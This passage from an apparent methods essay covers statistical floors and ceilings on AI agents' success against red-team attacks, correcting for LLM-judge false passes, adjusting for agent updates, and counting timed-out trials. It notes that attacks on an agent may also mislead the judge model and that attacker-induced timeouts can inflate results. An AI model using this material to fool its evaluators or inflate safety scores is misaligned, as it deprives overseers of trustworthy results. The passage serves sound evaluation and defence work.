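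The tester can prevent this by allowing version j an error probability of delta/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most delta, however many versions there are. The first version then needs 368 trials without a failure instead of 299, and the fifth needs 637. Sun and colleagues use the same weights to divide delta among rounds.

An agent can also change without a patch, for example when the provider updates the model or somebody adds a tool. When Yeon and colleagues added 1,000 harmless tools to a pool of 300, the ceiling on survival fell from 19% to 17% for distractors and from 22% to 19% for near-duplicates. One of the field's open problems, according to Bensalem and colleagues, is that guarantees weaken as deployment conditions drift.

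### Errors in scoring

Many exercises use an LLM to judge whether the agent passed. Yeon and colleagues checked their judge on 200 outcomes. Two of the researchers scored each outcome without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third person settled the 13 disagreements. The judge's verdict matched the final human one in 186 cases (93%). In the other 14, it wrongly recorded eight passes and six failures.

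Eight false passes in 200 is a rate of 4%, with a 95% upper limit of 7.1%. A 99% floor allows a failure rate of only 1%, so errors on this scale would make the floor meaningless.

To correct for false passes, the tester can subtract them before computing the floor. Suppose that in the running example, with 970 recorded passes in 1,000 trials, people check a random sample of 200 trials and also find eight false passes. The tester uses half of delta for the audit, which raises the upper limit on false passes to 7.7%, or 77 trials. At least 893 of the passes are then genuine. With the other half of delta, the formula for F failures (F = 107, λ = 0.25) gives a floor of 86.4%, compared with 95.5% for a judge that makes no mistakes.

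The tester has to audit trials from the same exercise. The agents in Yeon and colleagues' audit failed about half the time, which gave the judge many chances to miss a failure. The share of false passes would probably be lower with a better agent, because a judge cannot record more false passes than there are failures.

Another method estimates how often the judge is right about known passes and known failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

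corrected rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Here specificity is the share of true failures that the judge marks as failures, and sensitivity is the share of true passes marked as passes. For a cautious floor, the tester sets sensitivity to 1, so the agent gets no credit for passes that the judge marked as failures. The true failure rate is then the recorded failure rate divided by the specificity. In the running example, the upper limit on the recorded failure rate, computed at half of delta, is 4.7%. If specificity is at least 80%, the true failure rate is at most 5.9%, so the floor is 94.1%.

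Only 17 known failures are needed to support the 80% figure, provided the judge catches them all. But this repair assumes that the judge catches failures from new attacks as reliably as it caught the known ones. The judge is also an LLM, and it may read the same misleading text as the agent. If the red team finds an attack that misleads both, the floor will be too high, so a random audit of the exercise's own trials is safer.

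For a very high floor, checking every trial by hand can take less work than auditing the judge. A 99% floor needs only 299 trials in total, but to show that at most 0.5% of a large number of trials are false passes, people would have to check 736 of them without finding a false pass. Where possible, the tester should avoid relying on judgment and have a program check a fact, such as whether the money left the account.

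False passes are less of a problem for a ceiling, because they only make it higher than necessary. When Yeon and colleagues corrected for them, their ceiling of 20% fell to 18% for distractors and 15% for near-duplicates.

### Trials without a result

Some trials end in a timeout, a crash or output that the scoring program cannot read. Leaving them out can raise the floor. Suppose 970 of 1,000 trials pass, 10 fail and 20 time out. With λ at 0.5, the formula for F failures gives a floor of 97.9% if the tester drops the timeouts and 95.5% if the tester counts them as failures.

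The lower figure is correct because an attack may have caused the timeout. Singh warns that results from episodes with a defined outcome may not hold for all attempts if the attacker can affect which outcomes are defined. Repeating a trial until it produces a result has the same weakness, since it replaces the attempts that produced none. The tester may leave out a trial only under a rule applied before the agent starts the task, for example if the email server is already down.

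For a ceiling, the cautious choice is to count missing results as passes. When their judge returned an unreadable verdict, Yeon and colleagues retried up to three times, then recorded a failure if it was still unreadable. This would be cautious for a floor, but it can make their ceilings too low. The effect is small because this concerned fewer than 0.4% of trials.

### What a report has to state

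Even when all these conditions hold, a certificate covers only the period observed and, as Singh argues, gives no assurance about conduct afterwards unless observation continues. For readers to be able to check a floor, the report has to state:

- which success rate the floor applies to, the value of delta, and the formula with any constants fixed in advance;
- the exact version of the agent, with its model, instructions, tools and safeguards, and how many versions the developer tested;
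- who attacked, with what access and budget, and what they remembered from earlier campaigns;
- where the tasks came from, whether any appeared more than once, and what the developer learned from the results;
- the number of trials and failures, and the rule for stopping;
- who or what scored the trials and what an audit found, including, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends, whether the result is corrected for the judge's errors and which sources of chance the interval reflects;
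- how many trials had no result, and how the tester counted them;
- the dates of the first and last trials.
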